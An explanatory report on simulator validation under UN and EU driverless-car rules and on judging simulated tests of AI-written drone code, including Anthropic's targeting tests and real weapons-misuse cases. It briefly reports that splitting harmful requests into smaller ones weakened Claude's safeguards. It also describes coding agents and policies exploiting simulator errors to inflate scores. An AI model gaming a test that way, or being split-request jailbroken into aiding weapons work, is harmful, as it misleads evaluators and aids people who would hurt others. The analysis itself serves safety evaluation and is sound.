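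Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

Official guidance on both texts is unlikely before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that one group of experts tried to add advice on judging how much depends on a simulator, but couldn't agree on any.

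The UN texts set few numerical pass marks. They rely more on the company's safety management, safety case and reports after launch than on strict test methods, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says authorities would judge whether the simulations are suitable and could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

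London, an engineer at the simulator company rFpro, adds in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that manufacturers must explain any differences between simulated and real results, but that the draft doesn't prescribe how realistic a simulator has to be. rFpro has an interest in strict rules because it sells detailed simulators. But a June 2026 amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), supports London's description of the paperwork, since it would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools they use.

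The EU has had detailed rules since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which came with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited registrations possible for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, but did not change the requirements for simulators.

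### Working through an assessment

Those requirements are in Part 4 of the regulation's Annex III, which is available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published technical guidance on how to meet them. An invented example illustrates the steps. A driverless shuttle travelling at 50 km/h has to stop for a pedestrian. The simulator uses the same braking formula as the docking cart, speed² / (2 × μ × *g*), with a friction value μ of 0.7. It predicts that the shuttle will stop in 14.1 m, with 2 m to spare.

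The manufacturer starts with **purpose and scope**, stating what the simulation is for and how its results support the claim that the car is safe. The JRC suggests four levels of use, from lowest to highest: only exploring the design, choosing which physical tests to run, replacing some physical tests with simulated results, and replacing all of them.

The manufacturer also rates how critical the simulator is, which depends on how much a decision relies on it and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A simulator that provides the only evidence of how a car brakes for pedestrians needs the fullest assessment.

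The manufacturer records where each value in the simulator came from and how accurately it was measured. The JRC notes that a model can't be more accurate than the measurements behind it. If engineers know the friction coefficient only to within 0.1, more computing won't make the predicted stopping distance accurate to a centimetre. The manufacturer must also store every version of the simulator it uses for certification and show that its staff understand the simulator's limits.

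**Verification** checks whether the software solves its equations correctly. For example, a simple simulator might move the shuttle forward in steps of 10 milliseconds, using its speed at the start of each step. Because the shuttle slows down during each step, the simulator puts the stopping point about 7 cm too far ahead. Halving the step halves this error. Engineers keep shortening the step until the answer barely changes.

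They also change each input slightly to see which ones matter, a step called sensitivity analysis. In the braking formula, a 10% drop in friction adds 1.6 m to the stopping distance, and a 10% rise in speed adds 3 m. The shuttle's mass doesn't appear in the formula. So the engineers should focus on measuring friction and speed.

**Validation** compares the simulator with physical tests. The regulation lists possible measurements, including how often the sensors detect an object, the car's position over time and the moment it begins to brake. Engineers can validate the sensor model and the vehicle model separately or together. The manufacturer chooses how close the match has to be and must justify that choice.

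The JRC considers validation insufficient by itself, because physical data are hard to collect and cover only a limited range of situations. It also thinks simulators vary too much for regulators to set a single numerical threshold. That is a fair argument, but it means the company proposes its own tolerance, and it has the most to gain from a loose one.

The regulation also requires validation scenarios to be broad enough that the simulator will perform the same way in other scenarios. No finite number of tests can guarantee this, because a simulator that matches every test on dry asphalt may still mispredict how a car behaves on wet leaves.

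**Uncertainty** in the inputs has to carry through to the results. A common method is to run the simulation many times with values drawn at random from their plausible ranges. If the friction could be from 0.6 to 0.8, the shuttle's stopping distance ranges from 12.3 to 16.4 m. At 0.6, the shuttle needs 2.3 m more than originally predicted and hits the pedestrian. The manufacturer then has to measure the friction better or add a safety margin, for instance by making the shuttle brake earlier. Better measurement reduces uncertainty that comes from not knowing the friction, but it can't remove real variation from one stretch of road to the next.

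**Documentation and audit** come last. The manufacturer collects all of this in a "simulation handbook" and keeps it up to date for as long as it uses the simulator. The approval authority can audit the handbook and run its own physical tests. Under the UN regulation, the authority may also run confirmatory tests virtually if they stay within the simulator's capabilities, according to an explanatory proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Virtual tests are cheaper, but an authority that uses the manufacturer's simulator will repeat any mistake in the simulator's physics.

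### A pedestrian in simulation and on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran the same tests in a simulator and with a real self-driving car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They built a detailed digital copy of part of the site from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs.

In their scenario, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed at 1 m/s, stopped partway and then continued. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. Software picked random combinations of these values, simulated each one and calculated how comfortably the car met a safety rule. If the rule were to stay at least 2 m from the pedestrian, for example, the score could be

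smallest distance during the run − 2 m

A negative score means the car broke the rule, and a score just above zero means it narrowly complied. Fremont and colleagues then chose representative safe and unsafe tests and repeated them on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. Tests that were unsafe in simulation were therefore about nine times as likely to be unsafe on the track as those that were safe in simulation, so the simulator was very useful for choosing track tests.

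These figures are weaker evidence that the car is safe. Suppose the same percentages held for 1,000 randomly chosen tests, 50 of which the simulator marked as unsafe.

| Result in the simulator | Number of tests | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 50 | 31 |
| Safe | 950 | 63 |

The simulator would have cleared two-thirds of the situations that were dangerous on the track. The real share could be higher or lower, because Fremont and colleagues chose their track tests to represent different kinds of behaviour, not at random. The percentages are also uncertain because they could come from as few as 8 unsafe and 15 safe runs. The 95% intervals would then be roughly 31% to 86% for the unsafe runs and 70% to 99% for the safe ones.

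The paths of the car and the pedestrian were similar but not identical in simulation and on the track. Even repeated simulations of the same test differed somewhat, because the car's software didn't behave exactly the same way each time. Fixing the simulator's random seed can't remove that variation, so an evaluator has to repeat tests in the simulator as well as on the track.

This was one scenario with one car, in a simulator that copied the exact place where the track tests happened. A less careful copy would probably match the track results less closely.

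*Mind the Gap!* (2021) made a similar comparison between a small-scale self-driving vehicle and its digital twin, a simulated copy of that vehicle. It covered ordinary driving, accidental abnormal inputs, and inputs designed to fool the vehicle. Although the twin was a faithful copy, important differences remained, and the study concludes that they threaten testing methods that rely on simulation alone.

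The study also identified kinds of tests that engineers could skip in physical testing. In some, the outcome was the same in simulation and on the real vehicle. In others, the outcomes differed, but the system's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict what the real vehicle would do. Most handwritten or AI-written code has no such measure of uncertainty, and the nearest equivalent is often a physical margin, such as how many centimetres the docking cart has left when it stops.

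When physical tests are scarce, engineers can also compare simulators. The EU regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches, where possible, to estimate how much the results depend on their assumptions. If two simulators disagree, at least one must be wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right because they may share a mistake.

### Camera models and road records

A car simulator has to model the car's cameras as well as its brakes. London describes how rFpro separately checks its simulation of the weather and lighting, the materials that reflect the light, and the sensor that records it. The company compared its camera model with theory and experimental measurements as part of Sim4CamSens, a British research project. For fog, overcast skies and lighting, London mentions only comparisons with theoretical data.

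Agreement with theory is good evidence that the simulation software calculates light scattering correctly, but it doesn't show that a car's software will make the same mistakes in simulated fog as in real fog. Agnihotri and colleagues found only a weak correlation between scores in artificial and real fog, though their artificial fog was an effect added to photographs. A physics-based simulation might do much better, but researchers would have to make the same kind of comparison to find out.

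London also notes that a simulator's accuracy depends on how the user configures it, which makes products hard to compare. An industry group, ASAM, is working on standard measures of simulation quality.

It is also hard to choose what to measure in the simulator. Serious crashes are rare even in simulation, so engineers use warning signs such as the distance to the car in front. In October 2026, the European Commission presented the UN's experts with a test of two warning signs, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026): distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, which also takes closing speed into account. The test used records of real driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Someone comparing a random crash with a random stretch of normal driving could use distance to tell which was the crash about 88% of the time, or time to collision to do so about 83% of the time.

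So these measurements have some connection with real crashes, while most robot benchmarks have no comparable evidence for their partial-credit scores. But because cars are usually close together just before they collide, telling a crash from normal driving is much easier than predicting which car will crash next month, and neither task tests a simulator.

The most direct test would compare a manufacturer's simulated forecasts with how the same cars later performed on the road. The EU rules should produce suitable records, because manufacturers must report serious collisions without delay and send the approval authority a yearly report on the system's performance. If the simulator predicted one emergency stop per 1,000 km and the cars made five, engineers could look for the cause and correct the simulator. The comparison has to allow for differences in routes, weather and software versions,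 because cars that spend the year in easy traffic can match an optimistic forecast by luck.

### A simulation handbook for the docking test

Robot evaluators don't have to follow these rules, but they can use the same checklist. The next table applies it to a test like the docking example, in which a coding agent programs a wheeled robot entirely in simulation.

| Item | What the evaluator can fill in without a robot | What is usually missing |
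|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The task and the pass mark | Which result on a real robot the score should predict |
| Versions | The simulator, the model, the tools, the random seeds and the final code | Continued access to the same model |
| Data | The size of each injected error | The measurements behind those sizes |
| Limitations | A list of effects that the simulator leaves out | How much each effect changes the score |
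| Verification | Results with shorter time steps | Usually nothing, if someone runs the checks |
| Sensitivity | Scores at several levels of friction, delay and noise | The levels on the real robot |
| Validation | At most, agreement with another simulator | Paired trials on the robot |
| Uncertainty | Variation between runs and between programs | The error from wrong physics |
| Audit | Code and logs for outsiders to inspect | An independent tester with a robot |

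Existing tests cover different parts of this list. Holder's DroneBench has clear pass marks, but its allowances for mass and motor strength are not based on measurements. Kaufmann and colleagues had excellent data for their racing drone. For AI-written robot code, Fu and colleagues' trials with cubes come closest to a proper validation, while Andon Labs' benchmark includes a real flight but no matched trials.

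Of the JRC's four levels of purpose, a simulated test that only helps a developer find bugs is at the lowest and needs little validation. Using simulated scores to choose programs for robot trials is at the second level. Quoting a simulated score as the success rate on a real robot, without any robot trials, replaces physical testing entirely, which would be the top level for a car.

The guidance also includes scales from 0 to 4, adapted from NASA, for rating items such as record-keeping, input data and sensitivity analysis. Input data gets a 0 if there is no evidence of where the values came from, and a 4 if all of them trace back to the real system and have a stated accuracy. An evaluator could rate a robot benchmark the same way, but shouldn't average the ratings, because perfect records of every software version don't make up for having no measurements of the robot.

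Several of the items need only computing time, and they can make a score much more useful even when nobody has validated the simulator. For example, the two docking programs that brake from 1 m/s, one at 10 cm from the dock and the other at 13 cm, get the same simulated score. The evaluator can run both at many friction values and find that the first succeeds only when the friction coefficient μ is above 0.51, while the second needs only 0.39. If the report includes these limits, a warehouse owner can measure the floor's friction and see which program is likely to work.

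A sensitivity analysis works only for effects that the simulator includes, so it could not have revealed the depth cameras' blind zone in the charger experiment.

Validation is also much easier for a small robot than for a car. A carmaker can't let its car hit real pedestrians to find out how often the simulator is wrong, but the docking cart can bump into its dock forty times in an afternoon without hurting anyone. Its evaluator therefore has less reason to leave the validation row of the table empty.

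### When every run produces a new program

A car regulator assesses one product, and the manufacturer describes its software, fixes its operating domain and gives each version an identifier. A test of AI-written robot code often assesses a model that writes a different program each time. Engineers may validate a simulator with one program, then find that the next drives the robot twice as fast and depends on physics they never checked.

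The JRC's guidance gives its highest version-control rating to a simulator that has hardly changed and is used in nearly the same way as before. A major difference in use lowers the rating to 1, even if the simulator is the same. By that standard, every program that moves the robot in a new way weakens the earlier evidence.

Coding agents make this worse because they tend to fit their programs to the simulator. Carmakers also tune their software in simulation, so they can have the same problem, but they have to defend their safety case to an authority and remain responsible for their cars on the road. A coding agent's only goal is to improve its score, unless the evaluator gives it other goals.

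One solution is to validate the simulator for a range of physical behaviour instead of for a particular program. The EU regulation asks manufacturers to list their validation scenarios and the range of values they cover. For the docking cart, engineers could record braking from 0.2 to 0.8 m/s on the real floor, adjust the simulator until it matches, and check it against new recordings. The evaluator would then log the speeds and forces in every simulated run. If a program braked from 1.2 m/s, the evaluator would add a warning to its score that the run went outside the validated range.

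Such a check would have caught the navigation policies that learned to slide along walls. If the validation covered only driving without collisions, every contact with a wall would have produced a warning. The check could still miss a program that combines ordinary speeds and forces in an order nobody tested, so the evaluator still needs robot trials of several programs from the same model.

End-to-end driving systems use a single AI model to handle everything from the camera image to the steering. In a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs in October 2026, Japan warned that such systems are hard to inspect, that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. AI-written robot code is easier to inspect because an engineer can read it, find the line that starts braking at 10 cm and ask whether the robot can stop in that distance on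 the real floor. Inspection gets harder as programs grow longer, or when they call a neural network to interpret images.

Carmakers can also correct their simulators using reports they receive from cars on the road for years after approval. Developers of robot benchmarks usually publish a score and never learn how the programs would have worked on a physical robot.

### How accurate a ranking has to be

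It would be unreasonable to hold every robot benchmark to the standard for approving a car. Many evaluators only want to know which model writes better robot code, and a simulator can answer that question while being badly wrong about success rates. If its error for a program is the simulator score minus the robot score, then for programs A and B

simulated difference = real difference + (error for A − error for B)

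An error that is the same for both programs cancels out when their scores are compared. In the docking example, the errors for models A and B differ by only 3 points, too little to hide A's real lead of 14. But the simulator overstates B's score by 12 points more than it overstates the score of the engineers' program, which is enough to hide B's real deficit of 6.

To approve a vehicle, a regulator needs to know its actual failure rate, and that rate must be very low. Suppose the regulator accepts one serious failure in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, but the simulator leaves out an effect that causes one such failure in 1,000. The omitted failures alone would be ten times the acceptable rate. The same omission would not noticeably change a ranking of robot programs that fail 20% to 60% of the time.

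The case for a lower standard is weaker when models' scores are close. If two models score 3 points apart on the robot, a small difference in the simulator's errors for the two can reverse their order. The case is also weaker when one model has had more chance to tune its code in the simulator, since that may inflate its score more than the others'.

An evaluator who wants only a ranking can therefore write a shorter handbook than a carmaker, but still has to validate the simulator. The paired trials have to show that the simulator's errors, even if large, are similar for different models' programs. So the evaluator has to test programs from several models on the robot, including some that did very well in the simulator, because those are the most likely to have exploited its errors.

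## Judging simulated results that bear on misuse

When people might use AI-written robot code to harm or spy on others, a simulator that is too harsh can be more dangerous than one that is too lenient. It can make a model look harmless when its code, after a few repairs, would work on a real drone. A car regulator, by contrast, worries mainly about a simulator that is too lenient, because it could let an unsafe car onto the road.

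### Unequal costs of error

Suppose a company that runs an AI model is considering a filter that blocks requests for certain kinds of drone software. If *p* is the probability that the model can really do the harmful task, the filter is worth having when

*p* × harm the filter would prevent > cost of the filter

The filter would do harm mostly by mistakenly blocking honest users' requests. If that harm is 1 unit and the filter would prevent 20 units of harm if the ability is real, the company should add it when *p* is above 5%. If the filter would prevent only 10 units, the threshold rises to 10%.

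A warehouse owner may want to be 95% sure that a docking program works before installing it, so a simulated test that raises the probability from 2% to 15% wouldn't change the owner's decision. A similar increase in the probability that an ability is real should change the company's decision.

This reasoning can justify almost any restriction if somebody imagines a large enough harm, so the estimates of the harm and of the restriction's downsides need evidence too. Holder, who built DroneBench, argues that a biological weapon can do almost unlimited damage but a single drone can't. If so, a company needs stronger evidence to restrict drone code than to restrict comparable help with biology. False alarms also harm legitimate users, since a filter can't always distinguish a rescue team from a stalker.

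### Repeated attempts

A 20% success rate would be useless in a warehouse, but someone who can afford to fail may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If the simulator leaves out an effect that makes the program fail on a physical robot, all five attempts will fail for the same reason, so they are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such an omission, and that otherwise the program succeeds as often on the robot as in simulation.

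| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, no shared flaw | With a 50% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 34% |
| 20 | 99% | 49% |

In the last column, the chance never exceeds 50%, however many attempts there are. An evaluator who reports 67% or 99% treats doubt about the simulator as random variation that more attempts will overcome. This is like trying to remove a constant sensor offset by averaging.

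The table describes a program that nobody revises between attempts. The charger experiment showed that access to the robot can change the result completely. A flaw that causes the same failure every time is often easy to find, and a person who can watch the first failure, change the code and try again may fail only once or twice before fixing it.

Attempts can also be expensive. A failed flight may destroy the drone or alert the person it was meant to follow.

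Human targets, unlike a dock, may also resist. People who notice a drone can shut a door, and soldiers can hide or jam its signals. A simulator can include some of these responses, but its designers choose them in advance, while real opponents change theirs as they learn what works, so simulated scores will tend to be too high for targets that fight back. This matters less for covert surveillance, because people who don't know about the drone won't try to stop it.

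### Anthropic's simulated weapons tests

The most direct simulated evidence on misuse comes from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Models wrote software for a small simulated drone that had to hit a vehicle, drop a weight near a target, or reach a destination while its GPS failed or gave false positions. The drone had a camera and noisy sensors, and it flew in wind. After each launch, the model received the kind of information an engineer would get from a test flight, revised its code and flew the drone again.

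Some conditions changed with every launch. In the vehicle task, these included the drone's starting position and the vehicle's location, direction and speed. In the GPS task, the timing of the interference varied slightly. All the models faced the same sets of random conditions, so no model did better just because its conditions were easier.

Anthropic tested four of its own models and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weights model that anyone can download and run. The table shows how often they succeeded in some of the easier and harder settings. For the drops, a flight succeeded if its median miss was within 5 m.

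| Model | Parked, conspicuous vehicle | Moving vehicle | Low-contrast vehicle | Drop, still target | Drop, weaving target in gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 8% | Nearly 100% | 28% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 0% | 92% | 4% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 0% | Nearly 100% | 7% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 0% | 83% | Almost 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 92% | Almost 0% |

The GPS task followed the same pattern. With genuine GPS signals, every model except Sonnet 5 usually stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When GPS cut out, Opus 5 got within 5 m on about a third of its flights. No model succeeded in the hardest setting, which combined several kinds of false signal.

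These percentages don't all measure the same thing. The vehicle task counts every launch, including those made while the model was still debugging. A model that missed six times, fixed its code and then hit six times would score 50%, even though its final program might rarely miss. In the GPS task, the model had twelve practice flights, and Anthropic then scored its code on five new ones, which is much closer to testing a finished program.

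Anthropic also reports that in the vehicle task, Opus 5 hit the target on 20% of 540 launches spread evenly over nine settings. This average is a fair way to compare models, but it isn't a forecast for any real situation, because it depends on how many easy and hard settings the designers included.

### How much the steep fall shows

In the vehicle task, Opus 5's score fell from 80% to 47% when the vehicle moved, to 30% when Anthropic added roadside clutter and speed changes, and to 8% when the vehicle was hard to see. No model consistently solved the settings with camouflage, evasion or decoys. The programs depended on favourable conditions, but the drop on real hardware could be much larger or smaller.

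Anthropic acknowledges that its camera images are much simpler than real ones. This makes the task easier in some ways, since the code has less visual variety to handle. But a vehicle is also easier to hide in a simulated scene, so the low-contrast settings may be harder than their real equivalents. The test also made the task easier by giving the target's location in the first image. Anthropic adds that some real systems have separate equipment for a part of the job that caused most of the failures in the harder settings. Some of these differences raise the score and others lower it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

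The random variation is also narrower than real-world variation. Anthropic says that delays and differences between individual drones are among the things that make the real job hard, but the changes it lists between launches in the vehicle task mostly affect position and motion. A program could do well under all of them and still depend on exactly how one simulated drone responds to commands.

The 60 launches in each setting of the vehicle task came from only five coding sessions of twelve launches each, so the results are less precise than 60 independent launches would give. If the sessions' long-run success rates differ by a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the standard error of a model's score is 25/√5, or about 11 points. Opus 5's 10-point lead over Mythos Preview on the parked vehicle could therefore easily be luck, but its 65-point lead over Kimi K3 is too large for that.

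Scores of zero need the same care. If none of five sessions produces a working program, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% (the 95% upper confidence limit). Even a 1% success rate might matter, because sessions cost little and 300 of them would have a 95% chance of producing at least one working program. The user would still have to identify the working program, though. A simulator helps with that only if it is accurate, and testing every program on hardware is slow and conspicuous.

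### Whether the test separates the right models

One of Anthropic's two reasons for trusting simulation-only tests is that stronger models pass them and weaker ones fail. The spread of results in the table is more useful than the nearly identical scores that robot-arm policies got on LIBERO.

But a test can separate models clearly and still measure the wrong thing. A simulator that rewards exploiting its errors would also produce a wide spread of scores. The earlier navigation contest shows that simulated results can differ from robot results for this reason. Anthropic expects progress on its tests to bring real improvements, which is plausible for general skills such as finding bugs, but it has no paired flights to show how much of that progress carries over.

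The order of the models also depends on the task. Opus 5 led in most settings, but Mythos Preview did slightly better on one moving-target drop (77% against 76%) and clearly better on another with camouflage and obstacles (53% against 44%). Sonnet 5 beat Kimi K3 at the easiest drop but lost badly to it when the target moved. An evaluator can fairly conclude that the three leading models write better code for this simulator than the other two, but the order within each group is much less certain.

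Part of Opus 5's advantage came from writing its own small physics model of the drone and trying its controller there before using up a launch, which no other model did. Good engineers work in a similar way, so this may be a real strength. But a simulated drone's physics may also be easier to copy than a real one's, in which case Opus 5's lead could shrink on hardware. In Drone-Bench, Fable 5 built a rough copy of the environment for one sub-task before submitting its code. According to Anthropic, the copy didn't match the real test environment but still helped the model catch some easy bugs. So even an imperfect home-made simulator can be useful, and limiting official attempts restricts practice less than it seems to.

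### A floor in simulation

Anthropic says its results are "better interpreted as a floor rather than a ceiling". The models worked alone, without the internet or a library of complete solutions, and had a fixed number of flights. A motivated person could give them internet access, such a library and more flights, and could also read the flight data and test on real hardware. Anthropic says most of the weaker models' problems were mistakes that a human partner could help correct.

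As a claim about the simulator, this is convincing. People and better tools would rarely make the same model do worse in the same test. But a floor for real use requires more, because

result on hardware with help = simulated score + gain from help − loss from moving to hardware

Anthropic's argument shows that the gain from help is probably positive, but not that it is larger than the loss from moving to hardware. If a program scores 50% in simulation, help adds 20 points, and hardware takes away 40, the real result is 30%, well below the supposed floor of 50%.

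The size of each term depends on how many times the user has flown the drone. On the first flight, the user has had no chance to fix the code for the real drone, so the loss may be the larger term. After many flights, the user may have removed most of the loss. The SimEX method needed only five robot trials to do this, though its tasks were household jobs in which nothing tried to stop the robot. The floor argument is therefore stronger for a patient user with hardware and room to practise than for someone who will fly the model's first program once.

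In *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), a team used AI models to write a drone's command-and-control software, hosted on the drone itself, and tested it in simulation and in flight. The work took about two weeks of human time, whereas the team's earlier, hand-written control stations had taken years. But three generations of the team's students had already built such systems, so the team knew what to ask for and what a good answer looked like. A second version also usually takes less time than the first. The result supports the claim that human help matters, but it doesn't show that a beginner could do the same.

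The models Anthropic tested will also not remain the best available, so evaluators have to repeat the test as new ones appear. A score from a single test is at most a lower bound on what the model tested can do.

### Evidence from real misuse

Anthropic also takes the simulated results seriously because people already use its models for such work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six conventional-weapons cases that the company found and stopped over the past year. In four, users had Claude develop or refine software for weapons or targeting. The other two concerned buying goods and gathering information.

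A group in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since the group went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. A small team of freelancers in Russia tested software for a group of armed drones in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. That amounts to hardware-in-the-loop testing, so the flight was still simulated.

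These cases are strong evidence that some people want and value this help. Because they are separate from the simulated tests, they would matter even if the simulator turned out to be useless, but they also don't validate it. Nobody ran the same programs in simulation and in the physical world, the rocket is a different machine from the simulated drone, and its one known physical test probably failed. Even if it did fail, Claude's code may not have been at fault, because rockets can fail for many reasons unrelated to software.

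The cases can't provide a success rate, because they include only misuse that Anthropic detected and chose to describe as especially notable. Anthropic can't observe people who run open-weights models on their own computers. Also, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which came second and third in most of the simulated tests. What people attempted with other models may be weak evidence of what the strongest models would make possible.

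The simulated tests leave out people's efforts to fix failures. The group in Yemen had begun to repair a failure on the day it happened, and it had also built simulation tools that don't need Claude. People who misuse a model also face the sim-to-real gap, and they have a reason to try to close it.

### Drones that follow people

In August 2026, NBC News reported a physical test of AI-written drone code. According to OODA Loop's brief summary, *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*, programs built with widely available models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies controlled a consumer drone. The drone used facial recognition to follow a person around a house, flying through doorways and around lamps.

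A flight like this shows that nothing missing from a simulator makes the task impossible, at least in that house with that drone. No number of simulated flights can show that. The real flight doesn't show how often the code works. The summary also calls the flight "(mostly) human-free", and the amount of help matters a great deal. Restarting the program after a lost connection is much less help than choosing the best of twenty programs and correcting its route.

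The flight doesn't contradict the Drone-Bench result, in which Fable 5 flew a drone into a wall. A house is smaller than an office, people may have helped in different ways, and a program that works half the time can produce both a successful flight and a failed one. To compare the two results, an evaluator would have to fly both sets of code many times in the same building, with the same help.

News reports can also make a simulated result sound like a physical one. According to the headline of Bloj's article on GPT-6 Astra, the model can operate a drone to "surveil" people with full autonomy. The claim is based on Astra passing Drone-Bench's five sub-tasks, which run in software, so the benchmark doesn't show that a physical drone has done this. The headline may still well be true, and a company deciding on a filter would be wise to act as if it were.

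### What the model adds

None of these tests measures uplift, which is the difference that a model makes to what people can do:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

The same test score can correspond to different amounts of uplift. If a model's code succeeds 80% of the time, engineers who would have reached 75% without it gain 5 percentage points, while beginners who would have reached 2% gain 78. Uplift can also be saved time or money, which matters if a group already has the skills but not enough engineers.

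Anthropic and Holder disagree about how much the missing comparison matters. Anthropic says the expertise to write such software has been scarce and expensive, and that models remove this obstacle. It accepts that materials and manufacturing remain obstacles, and says it did not measure uplift. Holder thinks drone autonomy is fairly easy. Most of DroneBench's tasks took Holder an hour or two, the necessary knowledge fits in a few hundred lines of well-documented code, and a determined person could have done the work in 2022.

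Holder is a professional aerospace engineer, so the hour or two Holder spent doesn't show that the work is easy for others. The known misuse cases don't show this either, because Anthropic says the people who used Claude for weapons software already had expertise and hardware. Claude probably saved them time and labour. Evidence about beginners would have to come from an experiment that gives some people the model and others only ordinary tools, as *Project Fetch* did with two teams and a robot dog. With more people and a harmless drone task, such an experiment could measure how much the model helps beginners without anyone building a weapon.

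Holder is more worried about AI models that act on their own and could adapt a drone to a new purpose without a person asking. The argument that simulated scores are a floor rests largely on the help that people could provide, which an AI system acting alone might not have. The simulated score of a model working by itself is therefore a closer measure of this threat, although the model might have internet access that it lacked in the test.

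### Ability and willingness

A language model may be able to write harmful drone code but refuse to, or be willing but unable to write code that works. In *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models*, Tang, Chen and Ho (2024) scored willingness and ability separately. They gave language models more than 400 instructions for controlling a drone. Some were ordinary flying tasks, while others asked for deliberate harm, broke aviation rules, or would cause an accident that the user had not foreseen. Two AI judges assessed the replies, and a simulator checked the code for collisions.

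The models are long outdated, but the results still show why one score isn't enough. GPT-3.5-turbo produced code that ran without errors 98.5% of the time, but scored only 12.5% on recognising and avoiding dangerous requests. When Tang and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to its instructions, the safety score rose to 87.2%. The examples didn't change the model's weights, so the increase reflects its tendency to avoid dangerous requests far more than its abilities, and anyone who controls the instructions can leave the examples out.

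The models that were better at controlling drones also tended to be less safe. The trade-off doesn't look fixed, because GPT-3.5-turbo, when given a few examples, scored higher on refusing dangerous requests than any of the seven models did without them.

A model can score well on safety because it lacks ability. CodeLlama scored 99.1% on avoiding collisions but did poorly on producing working code and on basic flying. Code that doesn't run can't cause a collision, so part of that safety score may come from incompetence. A later version that wrote better code might be more dangerous even if it refused harmful requests just as often.

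An evaluator measuring ability therefore has to count refusals separately from failed attempts. If a model refuses 90 of 100 tasks and succeeds at 8 of the other 10, it scores 8% overall but succeeds at 80% of the tasks it attempts. The refusal rate also depends on how people ask. In a malware case, Anthropic found that Claude refused nine of ten openly harmful requests, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller requests.

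Willingness may also depend on how a model controls a robot. Holder cites research suggesting that a language model's safety training doesn't carry over easily when engineers turn it into a neural policy. If so, a refusal rate measured in chat would be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a drone.

### Decisions that need a physical test

How much evidence a decision needs depends on what happens if it is wrong and how easily somebody can reverse it.

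| Decision | Simulated evidence alone |
|---|---|
| Choose which abilities to test on hardware | Enough |
| Track progress from one model to the next | Usually enough, if the test stays the same |
| Add a filter or closer monitoring | Often enough, if honest users have a way round mistakes |
| State that a model can produce a working physical system | Not enough |
| Remove safeguards because a model scored badly | Not enough |
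| Let a model fly a drone without supervision | Not enough |

Weak evidence can support a precaution such as a filter, because a company can loosen the filter if it blocks too much. Anthropic added new filters for weapons development after it found real misuse, so its decision didn't rest on the simulated scores alone. It expects the filters to make mistakes, since much of the same engineering has harmless uses, but prefers to start with an imperfect safeguard and improve it.

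Filters on Claude have no effect on Kimi K3. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, so missing an ability in testing is more serious than it would be for a model the company can monitor. A high simulated score is a good reason to run physical tests before publishing, but a low score gives limited reassurance because users can later add tools, training and hardware that the test left out.

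Anthropic also uses its findings to support limits on access to advanced computer chips. Kimi K3 trails the leading models on these tasks in simulation, but the scores can't show how much of that gap comes from a shortage of chips or how long it would last.

When a drone flies unsupervised, a false pass again puts people at risk, as it does with a car. Anthropic expects that once models perform reliably, people will feel pressure to treat human oversight as an expense. It also says that judging a drone system's operational capability would take more realistic and varied experiments than Drone-Bench.

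Controlled physical tests don't have to involve weapons. Evaluators can have a drone find a volunteer in an office, reach a landing pad without GPS, or follow a moving cart at a safe distance. These tasks use many of the same abilities as harmful ones. Evaluators still have to infer from the harmless task to the harmful one, but they can describe how the two differ, and they avoid developing the harmful application themselves.

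Some of the methods already exist. Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel (2025), in *Test Methods and Benchmarking Performance Results for sUAS in Dense Urban Environments*, describe work at the University of Massachusetts Lowell under a US Army contract. They used nine test methods in more than 100 physical tests of eight small drone models. They aimed to compare aircraft, so the results don't measure how AI-written code performs. An evaluator could instead keep the aircraft the same and change only the program, with some programs from AI models and others from human engineers.

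Holder wants physical autonomy included in standard evaluations such as those of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Independent testers would be especially useful for evaluating misuse, where a developer has a stake in the result and can't publish every detail for others to check. A tester could withhold the details of physical trials from the developer, as Andon Labs did with Drone-Bench, and publish the success rates, the number of attempts and the amount of human help without releasing the code.
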